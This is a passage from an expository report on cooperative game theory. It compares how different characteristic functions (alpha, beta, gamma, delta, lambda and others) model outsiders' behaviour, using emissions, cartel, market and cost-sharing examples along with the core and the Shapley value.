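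Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis let each outsider consume only what he or she could obtain in some coalition smaller than the whole economy, here at most two units. Trader 1 can then guarantee a payoff of −1 and has good reason to leave. They prove that the core remains nonempty under this stricter test. An earlier definition by Yannelis goes further by requiring the outsiders' reactions to be feasible for all of them at once. A 1994 example by Holly shows that, with that restriction, even an ordinary exchange economy with three traders can have an empty core.

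## When is maximum joint payoff the right measure?

Hostile outsiders matter only if they can do a coalition some harm. Where they cannot, as with two towns that share a water purification plant, an analyst doesn't have to guess at their intentions. It is enough to find the coalition's maximum joint payoff, the largest total that it can reach with its own resources when no outsider acts against it:

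$$v(S)=\max\Bigl\{\sum_{i\in S}u_i(a):\ a\in A_S\Bigr\},$$

where $A_S$ is the set of joint actions that the members' own resources allow. The outsiders do not appear in the formula.

### When outsiders drop out of the calculation

Suppose that nothing the outsiders do changes the total payoff of $S$, so that this total is a function $U_S(\sigma_S)$ of the coalition's own strategy. Then

$$\max_{\sigma_S}\ \min_{\sigma_{N\setminus S}}\ U_S(\sigma_S)\;=\;\max_{\sigma_S}\ U_S(\sigma_S)\;=\;\min_{\sigma_{N\setminus S}}\ \max_{\sigma_S}\ U_S(\sigma_S),$$

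because each minimum is the minimum of a constant. The maximin guarantee equals the maximum joint payoff, whichever side moves first. Helpful or self-interested outsiders would leave the coalition with the same number. Without side payments, the same argument works if outsiders cannot change any single member's payoff, and $V_\alpha(S)$ and $V_\beta(S)$ are then identical. The constructions can disagree about a coalition only where there is an externality.

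The relevant effect is the one outsiders have on a coalition's payoff, not on its decisions. In the emissions game, firms 1 and 2 do best by emitting nothing, whatever firm 3 does, but firm 3 can still change their total payoff by 12.

The condition is very strong in a strategic game. If it holds for every coalition, it holds for single players, so each player's payoff depends only on his or her own action. Then $v(S)$ is the sum of what the members of $S$ can get alone, and nobody gains by cooperating. Players can still gain by cooperating in markets and joint projects, because some actions there, such as making a sale or building a shared plant, need the consent of everyone involved. These actions are in $A_S$ for the group but not in any member's individual strategy set.

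### An exchange market

Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, describe a market by its traders, the goods each owns at the start, and each trader's utility function. Utility is quasi-linear, and the traders are "motivated only by their own final holdings of goods and money", which rules out externalities. If trader $i$ starts with the bundle $a_i$ and ends with $x_i$, the worth of a coalition is

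$$v(S)=\max \sum_{i\in S}u_i(x_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S}x_i=\sum_{i\in S}a_i.$$

The members may redistribute what they own between them, but they have no claim on anyone else's goods.

Suppose a farmer has six sacks of grain, two bakers have none, and $x$ sacks are worth $12x-x^2$ dollars to each of them, for $x$ up to 6. Each extra sack is worth less than the one before, so a coalition that includes the farmer gets the most total value by sharing the grain equally. The farmer alone gets 36 dollars, the farmer and one baker get 54 in total, and all three get 60. The bakers get nothing without the farmer.

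Shapley and Shubik prove that every such market has a nonempty core, provided the utility functions are continuous and concave (extra units never become more valuable). One of their proofs uses prices. At 8 dollars a sack, each of the three wants exactly two sacks, so the farmer sells four. Each baker gets grain worth 20 for 16 dollars, a payoff of 4, and the farmer gets $20+32=52$. To see that no coalition can do better, let $p$ be the price and $y_i$ any other bundle. Trader $i$ could have chosen $y_i$ at that price but did not, so $i$'s payoff is at least

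$$u_i(y_i)-p\,(y_i-a_i).$$

If the members of $S$ only redistribute their own goods, the $y_i$ have the same sum as the $a_i$, so the price terms cancel when we add these inequalities. The members' payoffs therefore total at least $v(S)$. In the example, the farmer and one baker together have 56, two more than the pair could make by itself.

### When the worst outsiders can do is refuse to trade

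The second baker cannot take grain from the farmer or spoil a sale to the first baker. The farmer can do more harm, but only by keeping the grain, and the bakers' worth of 0 already allows for that. Shapley and Shubik's idea is that in games of this type, the worst outsiders can do to a coalition is refuse to trade with it.

Even though outsiders could affect a coalition by offering it a good deal, its maximum joint payoff, $v(S)$, is also what it can guarantee itself if two conditions hold. First, whatever the outsiders do, the members can carry out any plan among themselves and get the same payoff from it, so the coalition can guarantee at least $v(S)$. Second, the outsiders can always leave the coalition to its own resources, and it then gets at most $v(S)$, even if it sees their choice before acting. So $v(S)$ is exactly what the coalition can guarantee, whoever moves first.

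The maximum must cover only what a coalition can do with its own resources. If we maximised the bakers' total over everybody's actions, the farmer would give them all six sacks and their worth would be 54. If the farmer could also give them money, their worth would have no upper limit.

The first condition fails when players can harm one another. *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik, 1969) gives an example in which each player has a bag of garbage and must leave it in somebody's yard. With three players, a pair can dump its two bags on the third but cannot keep out the third player's bag. If each bag lowers the yard owner's payoff by 1, the pair is worth −1, although it would be worth 0 if the third player left it alone. All three together must keep all three bags, so they are worth −3. The core is empty because giving each pair at least −1 requires a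 total of at least −1.5, which is more than −3.

### Three towns and a market for gloves

Cost sharing usually meets both conditions. In the example from Kalai, call the three municipalities East, West and South. A coalition's worth is what its members save by building one plant instead of separate ones, $v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}c(i)-c(S)$, in millions of dollars:

| Coalition | Cost of separate plants | Cost of a joint plant | Worth |
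|---|---|---|---|
| East | 20 | – | 0 |
| West | 30 | – | 0 |
| South | 50 | – | 0 |
| East and West | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| East and South | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| West and South | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| All three | 100 | 80 | 20 |

If East refuses to join, West and South lose the chance of a cheaper plant but can still build for 80. The core contains every division of the 20 saved that gives West and South between 0 and 10 each and East the rest. The Shapley value gives East 10 and the others 5 each, so East pays 10 towards the plant, West 25 and South 45.

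A market can produce the same numbers, although the towns trade nothing. Suppose East owns 20 left gloves, and West and South own 10 right gloves each. A matched pair is worth 1 million dollars and a single glove is worth nothing. East and West can make 10 pairs, West and South can make none, and all three together can make 20, as in the table.

This is an instance of Shapley and Shubik's theorem that a TU game can arise from a market if and only if it is totally balanced, meaning that it has a nonempty core and still has one whichever players we leave out. To test for a nonempty core, we imagine that players can divide their time among coalitions. The lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* illustrate this with three players who each spend half their time in each of two pairs. The pairs' combined earnings must not exceed $v(N)$. The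 towns pass because their pairs would earn half of $10+10+0$, which is 10. The three-party parliament fails because its pairs would earn 1.5 when only 1 is available, so no market of this kind has the same characteristic function.

Shapley and Shubik turn a totally balanced game into a market by treating each player's time as a good for sale. A bundle of time is worth the most its owner could earn by dividing it among coalitions. Any totally balanced game can be represented this way, so the market model is less restrictive than it looks. But the theorem concerns only the coalition values, and does not rule out outsiders reducing a coalition's payoff in the situation from which an analyst derived those values.

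### The best case in the emissions game

For international pollution, Chander and Tulkens, in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, point out that the characteristic function must also reflect how the other players behave. A formula that leaves outsiders out has to fix their actions somehow. Suppose an analyst takes the most favourable case, the largest total a coalition gets under any combination of everybody's actions:

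$$v^{\text{best}}(S)=\max_{\sigma_S,\,\sigma_{N\setminus S}}\ \sum_{i\in S}u_i(\sigma_S,\sigma_{N\setminus S}).$$

In the emissions game, outsiders help a coalition most by emitting nothing:

| Coalition | Its own best choice | Best-case worth |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | Emit one unit | $5-3=2$ |
| Two firms | Emit nothing | 0 |
| All three firms | Emit nothing | 0 |

The three firms' separate claims total 6, but together they can get only 0. Each firm's claim assumes that it emits a unit while the other two emit nothing. If all three emit a unit, each gets −4. Superadditivity fails even for two firms, which can claim 2 each separately but only 0 as a pair.

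Side payments are not to blame, because two firms cannot both get 2 without them either.

Using an optimistic characteristic function of this kind means assuming that outsiders will help a coalition, or at least not hinder it, even when doing so lowers their own payoff. An outsider that emits nothing gets 2 less than it would from its dominant strategy. The assumption may be reasonable for one coalition whose neighbours have already promised restraint, but it cannot be reasonable for every coalition at once, which is what the core would require, and with these worths the core is empty.

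### Best cases as upper limits

The same numbers make more sense as ceilings. Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, argue that optimistic worths belong with the anti-core, which reverses the inequalities of the core:

$$\sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N)\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i\in S}x_i\le v(S)\ \text{ for every coalition } S.$$

In the emissions game, no pair may then get more than 0. Since the total is 0, the remaining firm must get at least 0. This applies to every firm, so the only possibility is (0, 0, 0).

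The worths for hostile outsiders, by contrast, allow very unequal divisions such as (−10, 5, 5). Firms 2 and 3 each get 5 in this division, but a firm could get only 2 even if the others chose their emissions entirely to suit it. Atay and Trudeau see limiting a coalition to its best-case payoff as partly about fairness and partly about stability, because a coalition that gets more may drive the others away.

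The limits are useful only if the best case is sensible. If an outsider could raise a coalition's payoff by 1 while lowering its own by 10, $v^{\text{best}}$ would include that gift. Atay and Trudeau exclude both such gifts and spiteful threats by assuming that outsiders always maximise their own joint payoff. In their model, the uncertainty is about who acts first.

### Going first and going last

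In most of their paper, other players' actions change which actions are possible, but not what a given action earns. The effect is negative if outsiders use up opportunities and positive if they create them.

A queue is a simple negative case. Suppose three people each have a job for a machine that does one job an hour. Each hour until their own job is finished costs person 1 $3, person 2 $2 and person 3 $1. The cheapest order is 1, 2, 3, which costs $10 in total.

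| Coalition | Worth if it goes first | Worth if it goes last |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | −3 | −9 |
| {2} | −2 | −6 |
| {3} | −1 | −3 |
| {1, 2} | −7 | −12 |
| {1, 3} | −5 | −9 |
| {2, 3} | −4 | −7 |
| {1, 2, 3} | −10 | −10 |

A coalition could also send some members ahead and keep others back until the outsiders have chosen. Atay and Trudeau define a coalition's optimistic worth as its best result over all such arrangements and its pessimistic worth as the worst. They prove that with negative effects, a coalition always does best when all its members go first and worst when they all go last, so allowing it to split up changes neither worth.

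They also show that any division that respects the ceilings respects the floors. Suppose the outsiders get no more than they would by going first. Then $S$ gets at least $v(N)$ minus what the outsiders would get by going first. The grand coalition can let the outsiders go first and $S$ go last, so $v(N)$ is at least the sum of what the two groups get in that order. Therefore $S$ gets at least what it would by going last.

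The ceilings are a stricter test than the floors. The floors alone permit payoffs of (−7, −5, 2), where the other two pay person 3 five dollars to go last. Person 3 then makes a profit of 2, even though their job would cost them 1 if they had the machine to themselves. The ceilings rule this out, but some payoffs always satisfy them, because if everyone follows the cheapest order and nobody pays anybody, no coalition does better than it would by going first.

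Similar limits apply to sharing a river. One doctrine of international law lets a country use any water that flows through its territory, which sets a ceiling for each group of countries. Another gives a country an absolute right to the water that enters the river on its territory, which sets a floor. Atay and Trudeau cite a result by Ambec and Sprumont that exactly one division of the benefits satisfies both. That division gives each country what it adds to the maximum joint payoff of the countries upstream of it.

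When players' actions benefit others, a coalition does worst if it goes first. The most harm outsiders can do is to stay inactive, so the coalition's worth against hostile outsiders is again what it can achieve with its own resources. The refusal-to-trade argument for markets therefore also applies to facilities that others can extend or share.

A coalition does not always do best by going last, however. In one of Atay and Trudeau's examples, three people buy units of a good. The first four units cost 14, 9, 7 and 3, and each further unit costs 1. Person 1 values two units at 6 and 3, person 2 values two at 12 and 6, and person 3 values three at 12, 8 and 4. If persons 2 and 3 buy together, they make 8, and waiting for person 1 doesn't help, because person 1 won't buy at the high initial cost. But if person 3 buys three units first, at a loss of 6, person 1 gains by buying two more. Person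 2 can then buy two units at a cost of 1 each and make 16, so persons 2 and 3 together make 10.

Optimistic worths cannot serve as upper bounds here. On their own, person 1 can get 7 at best and each of the others 0, but the three together make 15, so every division gives someone more than their bound. An analyst who uses optimistic worths as upper bounds therefore has to check that some division satisfies them, unless the effects are negative in Atay and Trudeau's sense.

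The emissions game lies outside these theorems because emissions lower other firms' payoffs directly. Atay and Trudeau, who discuss such effects more briefly, note that the analyst must decide whom to charge for them. They describe Trudeau and Rosenthal's study of pipeline use, in which a coalition has to compensate outsiders for its pollution. If the emissions game had that rule, a firm that emitted one unit while the others emitted none would gain 2 and owe 6, so it would choose not to emit. Every coalition's best-case worth would then be 0, and the separate claims would add up to what the three firms can get together.

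## What if outsiders pursue their own interests?

Self-interested outsiders won't sacrifice their own payoffs to hurt or help a coalition. The analyst must still decide whether they act separately or together, and whether they react to the coalition's actions. Different answers produce different characteristic functions, which researchers label with Greek letters.

### Outsiders who act separately

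In 1997, Chander and Tulkens proposed treating the coalition as one player and each outsider as a separate player. These players then reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. For a coalition $S$, it is a combination $\sigma^*$ with

$$\sum_{i\in S}u_i(\sigma^*)\ \ge\ \sum_{i\in S}u_i(\sigma_S,\sigma^*_{N\setminus S})\ \text{ for every } \sigma_S,\qquad u_j(\sigma^*)\ \ge\ u_j(\sigma_j,\sigma^*_{-j})\ \text{ for every outsider } j \text{ and every } \sigma_j,$$

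where $\sigma^*_{-j}$ lists the strategies of everyone except $j$. The gamma worth of the coalition is its total in this equilibrium, $v^\gamma(S)=\sum_{i\in S}u_i(\sigma^*)$.

Outsiders in the emissions game emit one unit each. A firm on its own also emits one unit and gets −4. A pair emits nothing, but each member loses 3 from the outsider's unit, so the pair gets −6 in total. All three firms together get 0. The core contains every division of this total that gives each firm between −4 and 6. It includes the equal division (0, 0, 0) but not (−10, 5, 5), which is in the core when outsiders are hostile.

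Chander and Tulkens were studying treaties on cross-border pollution. Karl-Göran Mäler had assumed that outsiders are hostile in a model of acid rain where emissions have no upper limit. Outsiders can then do a coalition unlimited harm, so no coalition can block anything and the core contains every efficient outcome. Mäler concluded that the core was useless for this problem. Chander and Tulkens instead blamed that assumption, because hostile outsiders may not be maximising their own payoffs.

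In their model, the members of a new coalition cut their emissions, outsiders emit at least as much as before, and total pollution falls. Outsiders therefore get a free ride, as the firm outside a pair does in the emissions game.

Chander and Tulkens nevertheless proved that the gamma core is nonempty if each extra unit of pollution does the same damage. The result also holds when each extra unit does more damage than the last, provided that all countries value the environment identically or that the value of a cleaner environment doesn't fall too fast as pollution declines. They proved this by constructing a treaty that compensates each country for the output it gives up and divides the bill among the countries in proportion to the damage that one more unit of pollution would do to each.

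Suppose that a unit of emissions costs firm 1 4, firm 2 3 and firm 3 2, instead of 3 each. Without a treaty, each firm still emits one unit, and their payoffs are −7, −4 and −1. Under the treaty, no firm emits, and each is compensated for the benefit of 5 it gives up. Firm 1 pays four ninths of the total compensation of 15, firm 2 three ninths and firm 3 two ninths. This leaves firm 1 with about −1.67, firm 2 with 0 and firm 3 with about 1.67. In effect, the firm that suffers most from pollution pays about 1.67 to the one that suffers least. Under the gamma assumption, no firm or pair can do better by leaving the treaty.

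### Outsiders who stay together

If firm 1 refuses to join the agreement in the original game, then under gamma firms 2 and 3 stop cooperating, emit one unit each, and get −4 each. They would get −3 each if they kept cooperating. Splitting up punishes firm 1 but also lowers their own payoffs by 1 each, so a milder form of the objection to hostile outsiders applies to gamma too.

The alternative is to let the outsiders act as one bloc. This idea comes from Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, who distinguished a gamma rule, under which a group falls apart when a member withdraws, from a delta rule, under which the remaining members stick together. Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, give the corresponding formula. The coalition's condition is the same as under gamma, but the outsiders now maximise their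 joint payoff:

$$\sum_{j\in N\setminus S}u_j(\sigma^*)\ \ge\ \sum_{j\in N\setminus S}u_j(\sigma^*_S,\sigma_{N\setminus S})\ \text{ for every } \sigma_{N\setminus S}.$$

A single firm in the emissions game now faces a pair that emits nothing, so it emits one unit and gets 2. A pair faces a single outsider, as before, and gets −6. Each firm needs at least 2 to stay in the grand coalition, but the coalition's total is 0, so the core is empty.

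Chander (1998), in *International Treaties on Global Pollution*, gives an example with the same pattern. Each of three identical countries produces $\sqrt{p}$ by emitting $p$ units, and every unit emitted reduces each country's payoff by 1. Without an agreement, each country gets $-\tfrac14$. A worldwide treaty gives each $\tfrac1{12}$, so a country that expects the other two to remain separate will sign. If the other two already have a pact, the third country gets $\tfrac18$ by staying out, so it won't sign. Chander concludes that partial agreements can endanger a worldwide one, even if they make everyone better off at first.

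Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, defend the gamma assumption as a farsighted threat. They argue that countries should threaten to dissolve the agreement if an important country leaves, because the prospect of no cooperation will keep that country in. They accept that it may be rational to continue without a minor country. In the emissions game, firms 2 and 3 each lose 1 by carrying out the threat, but each gains 3 if it brings firm 1 back. The argument is good if firm 1 can return or believes the threat before leaving, but if firm 1 has left for good, firms 2 and 3 have no reason to split up.

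In some games, however, outsiders gain immediately by splitting up. Suppose three firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs independently, each produces 3 units and earns 9. A cartel of all three produces 6 units and earns 36, or 12 each. If one firm leaves and the other two stay together, the pair earns 16, or 8 each. They would earn 9 each by splitting up, so they will split, and the firm that left will also earn 9 instead of 12. Here the gamma assumption is a forecast of what outsiders will do, whereas in the emissions game it depends on a threat that would hurt the outsiders if they carried it out.

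### A coalition that moves first

Gamma and bloc delta have the coalition and the outsiders choose at the same time. Marini and Currarini, in *A sequential approach to the characteristic function and the core in games*, instead assume that a coalition can exploit a first-mover advantage. It commits to a strategy, and the outsiders then reach an equilibrium among themselves. If $r(\sigma_S)$ is that equilibrium, the lambda worth is

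$$v^\lambda(S)=\max_{\sigma_S}\sum_{i\in S}u_i\bigl(\sigma_S,r(\sigma_S)\bigr).$$

Moving first makes no difference in the emissions game because outsiders emit one unit whatever the coalition does. A coalition's worth is again −4 for one firm, −6 for two and 0 for three.

In the cartel example, committing to an output first changes what a coalition can earn. If one firm commits to 6 units, the others cut their output to 2 units each. The price is then 2, and the leader earns 12 instead of 9. A pair that leads earns 18 instead of 16. Since each firm can earn 12 alone by leading, the only division of 36 in the core is 12 each.

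A coalition never loses by leading if outsiders have a unique reply to each commitment, because it can always commit to what it would have done under gamma. It also gets at least as much under gamma as under beta, where outsiders choose the strategy that hurts it most before it replies. Higher worths are harder to satisfy, so the cores shrink:

$$C^\lambda\ \subseteq\ C^\gamma\ \subseteq\ C^\beta\ \subseteq\ C^\alpha.$$

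The smallest of these cores can be empty. In an example from Chakrabarti and colleagues, two firms choose outputs $a_1$ and $a_2$ between 0 and 1. Firm 1 earns $a_1(1-a_1-2a_2)$ and firm 2 earns $a_2(1-2a_1-a_2)$. If firm 1 commits to $\tfrac12$, firm 2's best reply is to produce nothing, and firm 1 earns $\tfrac14$. Firm 2 can likewise earn $\tfrac14$ by committing first. But together they can earn at most $\tfrac14$, with one of them idle, so they cannot both get what each could earn by committing first.

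Marini and Currarini prove that the lambda core is nonempty in games with strategic complements, where a player who does more gives the others a reason to do more. In both Chakrabarti and colleagues' example and the cartel example, each firm instead wants to produce less when another produces more. The cartel example still has a nonempty lambda core, so strategic complements are sufficient but not necessary.

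The two-firm game also shows that the gamma assumption alone doesn't always determine a coalition's worth. If both firms choose at once, any outputs that add up to $\tfrac12$ form a Nash equilibrium, and firm 1 can earn anything from 0 to $\tfrac14$. Chakrabarti and colleagues' formula for gamma uses the equilibrium that is best for the coalition, so it assigns each firm a worth of $\tfrac14$, although no single equilibrium gives both firms that much.

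Authors also use the labels differently. Fan and Wang (2025), in *The w-value*, design a system of pollution permits whose outcome lies in what they call the gamma core. In their formula, outsiders respond to the emissions the coalition has chosen, so it is a lambda function in this report's terms. The gamma and lambda functions agree when each unit of pollution does the same damage. If the damage per unit rises with total pollution, outsiders emit less when the coalition emits more, so a coalition that moves first can gain by polluting more.

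### Outsiders who do not react

The letter delta has a second, unrelated meaning. Petrosyan and Zaccour proposed in 2003 that outsiders simply keep the strategies $\sigma^{NE}$ that they use in the Nash equilibrium without any coalitions, while the coalition does the best it can:

$$v^{\delta}(S)=\max_{\sigma_S}\sum_{i\in S}u_i\bigl(\sigma_S,\sigma^{NE}_{N\setminus S}\bigr).$$

This report calls this function "equilibrium delta" and the one based on Hart and Kurz "bloc delta." The two are easy to confuse. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Reddy and Zaccour in their account of bloc delta, and Gromova and colleagues cite the same paper for equilibrium delta. The two functions can give very different values. In the emissions game, a single firm's value is −4 under equilibrium delta and 2 under bloc delta.

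Chander and Tulkens ask why outsiders should leave their strategies unchanged when a coalition forms. In the cartel example, a pair that expects the third firm to keep producing 3 units cuts its own output from 6 to 4.5 and expects to earn 20.25, more than the 18 its members earn separately. But once the pair produces less, the third firm will want to produce more. In the gamma equilibrium, the third firm produces 4 units and the pair earns only 16, less than its members earned separately, so superadditivity fails under gamma.

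Two further functions have the members of $S$ keep to their part of the plan $\sigma^{c}$ that is best for the grand coalition. The zeta function is the simplified maximin guarantee described earlier, with hostile outsiders. The eta function assumes that outsiders return to their equilibrium strategies:

$$v^\zeta(S)=\min_{\sigma_{N\setminus S}}\sum_{i\in S}u_i\bigl(\sigma^{c}_S,\sigma_{N\setminus S}\bigr),\qquad v^\eta(S)=\sum_{i\in S}u_i\bigl(\sigma^{c}_S,\sigma^{NE}_{N\setminus S}\bigr).$$

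Gromova and colleagues interpret both as what happens when the grand coalition breaks up and only the members of $S$ keep their promises. But keeping these promises may no longer make sense. Under eta, a single firm in the emissions game gets −6 because it emits nothing while the others emit one unit each. It would get −4 if it also emitted one unit.

The table compares the six functions in the two examples. The grand coalition is worth 0 in the emissions game and 36 in the cartel game under all six. In the cartel game, each firm produces 2 units under the cooperative plan, and hostile outsiders produce enough to drive the price to 0.

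| Function | Coalition | Outsiders | Emissions: one firm | Emissions: two firms | Cartel: one firm | Cartel: two firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | Best reply | Reply separately | −4 | −6 | 9 | 16 |
| Bloc delta | Best reply | Reply as one player | 2 | −6 | 16 | 16 |
| Lambda | Commits first | Reply separately | −4 | −6 | 12 | 18 |
| Equilibrium delta | Best reply | Keep equilibrium strategies | −4 | −6 | 9 | 20.25 |
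| Eta | Keeps the plan | Keep equilibrium strategies | −6 | −6 | 8 | 20 |
| Zeta | Keeps the plan | Hostile | −12 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Only bloc delta makes the core empty in either game.

### How much work each function takes

Gromova and colleagues recommend eta mainly because it is cheap to compute. With $n$ players, it requires one optimisation, to find the cooperative plan, and one Nash equilibrium. The rest is substitution, although there are still $2^n-1$ worths to fill in. They count the problems for the other functions as follows:

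| Function | Optimisation problems | Equilibrium problems | Total for ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha or beta | $2^n-1$ | 0 | 1,023 |
| Zeta | $2^n-1$, with fewer variables | 0 | 1,023 |
| Equilibrium delta | $2^n-n-1$ | 1 | 1,014 |
| Gamma | 0 | $2^n-n$ | 1,014 |
| Eta | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The totals for gamma and equilibrium delta are the same, but an equilibrium is usually much harder to find than an optimum, because each player's problem depends on the solutions to the other players' problems. Gromova and colleagues acknowledge that gamma may be the most realistic of these assumptions, but set it aside because of this difficulty. For their own function, they also assume that the Nash equilibrium and the cooperative plan are unique.

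They prove that, in any game, equilibrium delta gives a coalition at least as much as alpha, beta or eta does, and that zeta gives it no more than any of those three. Either alpha or eta can give the larger payoff, because hostile outsiders lower the coalition's payoff under alpha, while keeping to the old plan lowers it under eta.

### A pollution game over time

Gromova and colleagues illustrate these relations with a differential game, in which players choose how to act at every moment over a period of time. Country $i$ emits a flow $u_i(t)$ between times $t_0$ and $T$, and all emissions add to a common stock $x(t)$. Its payoff is

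$$J_i=\int_{t_0}^{T}\Bigl(b_iu_i-\tfrac12u_i^2-d_i\,x\Bigr)\,dt,$$

where $b_i$ determines what it earns by emitting and $d_i$ is the damage that each unit of the stock does to it per unit of time. Let $D_S$ be the sum of $d_i$ over the members of $S$.

A unit emitted at time $t$ stays in the stock until $T$, so it causes country $i$ a total loss of $d_i(T-t)$. A country that considers only its own losses emits $b_i-d_i(T-t)$. A member of a coalition that considers all its members' losses emits $b_i-D_S(T-t)$, and under a worldwide agreement a country emits $b_i-D_N(T-t)$. A hostile outsider emits the maximum, $b_i$. Since a country's best emissions don't depend on what others emit, gamma and lambda coincide with equilibrium delta in this game, and gamma requires no extra computation.

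The explicit formulas for the four functions imply that

$$v^\delta(S)-v^\alpha(S)=v^\eta(S)-v^\zeta(S)=\tfrac13\,D_S\,D_{N\setminus S}\,(T-t_0)^3,$$

$$v^\delta(S)-v^\eta(S)=v^\alpha(S)-v^\zeta(S)=\tfrac16\,s\,D_{N\setminus S}^2\,(T-t_0)^3,$$

where $s$ is the number of members and delta is equilibrium delta.

The first line is the coalition's loss from the outsiders' hostility. At time $t$, hostile outsiders together emit $D_{N\setminus S}(T-t)$ more than self-interested ones, and each extra unit reduces the coalition's payoff by $D_S(T-t)$. The formula is the product of these two amounts, added up over time. The second line is the loss from keeping to the old plan. Each member emits $D_{N\setminus S}(T-t)$ less than would be best for the coalition, and the resulting loss grows with the square of that difference.

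Suppose all countries are identical. A coalition facing two outsiders ends up with the same amount whether it keeps its promises to self-interested outsiders or is free to defend itself against hostile ones. With three or more outsiders, it ends up with less if it keeps its promises to self-interested outsiders.

The cost of hostility is the same for a coalition as for its complement, because swapping $S$ and $N\setminus S$ leaves the product $D_SD_{N\setminus S}$ unchanged. For this reason, alpha and equilibrium delta give every country the same Shapley value, and so do zeta and eta. To see why, let $g(S)$ be the gap between the two functions, and suppose country $i$ arrives just after a group $P$. The gap then changes by $g(P\cup\{i\})-g(P)$. If the countries arrive in the reverse order, $i$ comes after everyone who followed it before, and the gap changes by

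$$g(N\setminus P)-g\bigl(N\setminus(P\cup\{i\})\bigr)=g(P)-g(P\cup\{i\}).$$

The two changes cancel. Every order has a reverse, so the gap adds nothing to any country's average.

An analyst who uses the Shapley value in this game therefore doesn't have to decide whether outsiders are hostile or self-interested. But Gromova and colleagues warn that this need not hold in other games. It fails in the emissions game when a unit costs the firms 4, 3 and 2. Firm 1 then gets 8 less if outsiders are hostile than if they are self-interested, while the other two get 5 less if firm 1 is hostile. As a result, firm 1's Shapley value is 1.5 higher under equilibrium delta than under alpha.

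### Worths that depend on how outsiders are grouped

Gamma and bloc delta each settle in advance how the outsiders are grouped. A partition function, which Thrall and Lucas introduced in 1963, leaves this open. A partition $\pi$ divides all the players into coalitions that don't overlap, and the function assigns a worth $v(S,\pi)$ to each coalition $S$ in each partition. If every coalition acts as one player and they reach a Nash equilibrium, the emissions game has these worths:

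| Partition | Worths |
|---|---|
| Three separate firms | −4 for each firm |
| A pair and a single firm | −6 for the pair, 2 for the single firm |
| All three together | 0 |

There are three ways to form a pair, so the full list has ten numbers instead of seven. The three extra numbers are there because each single firm has two worths. For a single firm, gamma uses −4 and bloc delta uses 2.

A game has positive externalities if a coalition gains whenever two outside groups merge, and negative externalities if it loses (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026, *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*). Pollution agreements and cartels have positive externalities, since outsiders who cooperate emit or produce less. With positive externalities, gamma is the most pessimistic assumption about how outsiders are grouped, and bloc delta is the most optimistic. With negative externalities,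 the reverse is true. Chander's example of negative externalities is trade blocs, which can worsen the terms on which other countries trade.

In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's model, a coalition assigns a probability to each possible grouping of the outsiders and calculates its expected worth:

$$v^h(S)=\sum_{\pi\ni S}h_S(\pi)\,v(S,\pi).$$

Suppose each firm in the emissions game thinks that if it left, the other two would stay together with probability $p$. It then expects $2p-4(1-p)=6p-4$ from leaving. The three firms have only 0 to divide, so the core is nonempty exactly when $p\le\tfrac23$. For the cartel, the upper limit on $p$ is $\tfrac37$.

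For larger symmetric games with positive externalities, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos find a nonempty core when coalitions believe that outsiders become less likely to form large groups as their number grows. They justify this belief by the difficulty of coordinating many players. However, the formal condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because beliefs qualify only if adding an $(n+1)$th player reduces a coalition's expected worth to at most $n/(n+1)$ of what it was. The expected worth must therefore fall at least as fast as an equal share of a fixed total would.

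An analyst who can work out how outsiders will regroup does not need probabilities. Kóczy treats the players left behind as a smaller game, solves it first, and uses the result to determine whether those who leave would gain. After one firm leaves in the emissions game, the other two would get −6 together or −8 apart, so they stay together. The firm that left gets 2, and no agreement among all three is stable. In the cartel game, the remaining firms split up, the firm that left gets 9, and an equal division of the cartel's profit is stable.

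Chander and Tulkens considered partition functions for their work on climate treaties but decided against them. They found few general results to build on and did not think every partition was equally plausible. Other researchers have used them for numerical work. Eyckmans and Finus, for example, divided the world into six regions and computed the equilibrium for each of the 203 partitions. Ten outsiders alone can group themselves in 115,975 ways, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that a coalition's beliefs may be no more than a rule of thumb when there are many players.

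## Does a coalition's worth reflect what its threats cost?

A coalition's maximin guarantee depends only on its own members' payoffs, not on how much outsiders would lose by holding the coalition to that amount. Luce and Raiffa criticise the characteristic function for this in *A Survey of the Theory of Games* (1954), using an example they credit to McKinsey. Player 1 has no choice to make, and player 2 chooses between two outcomes, which pay players 1 and 2 (0, −1000) and (10, 0) respectively.

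Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by choosing the first outcome, so $v(\{1\})=0$. Player 2 can get 0 by choosing the second, so $v(\{2\})=0$. Together they can get 10. The players are symmetric in these worths, so the Shapley value is (5, 5). Player 1 would therefore transfer 5 to player 2, whose only way to put pressure on player 1 is to choose the first outcome and lose 1000.

The two zeros come from different choices, and no outcome gives both players 0. Kohlberg and Neyman trace the difficulty to the way the construction lets a coalition use one strategy to raise its own payoff and another to lower the outsiders' payoff, although it can play only one of them. The objection dates from the start of the theory, when von Neumann and Morgenstern noticed that some changes of strategy help both sides and asked, "Does our approach not disregard this aspect?" Shapley wrote in 1953 that the characteristic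 function doesn't distinguish threats that damage only the threatened party from threats that damage both.

Despite this example, Luce and Raiffa still regarded the characteristic function as a fair general description of coalitions' strength, though one that misses some differences between games.

### Nash's variable threats

In his 1950 paper on bargaining, Nash took the outcome of a failed negotiation as given. In 1953 he let the players choose it. Each player first announces a threat, which is the strategy he or she will use if they fail to agree. These strategies give payoffs $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, called the disagreement point. With transferable utility, the players then choose the outcome with the largest total, $s$, and share the gain over the disagreement point equally. Player 1 ends up with

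$$\pi_1+\tfrac12\,(s-\pi_1-\pi_2)=\tfrac12 s+\tfrac12(\pi_1-\pi_2),$$

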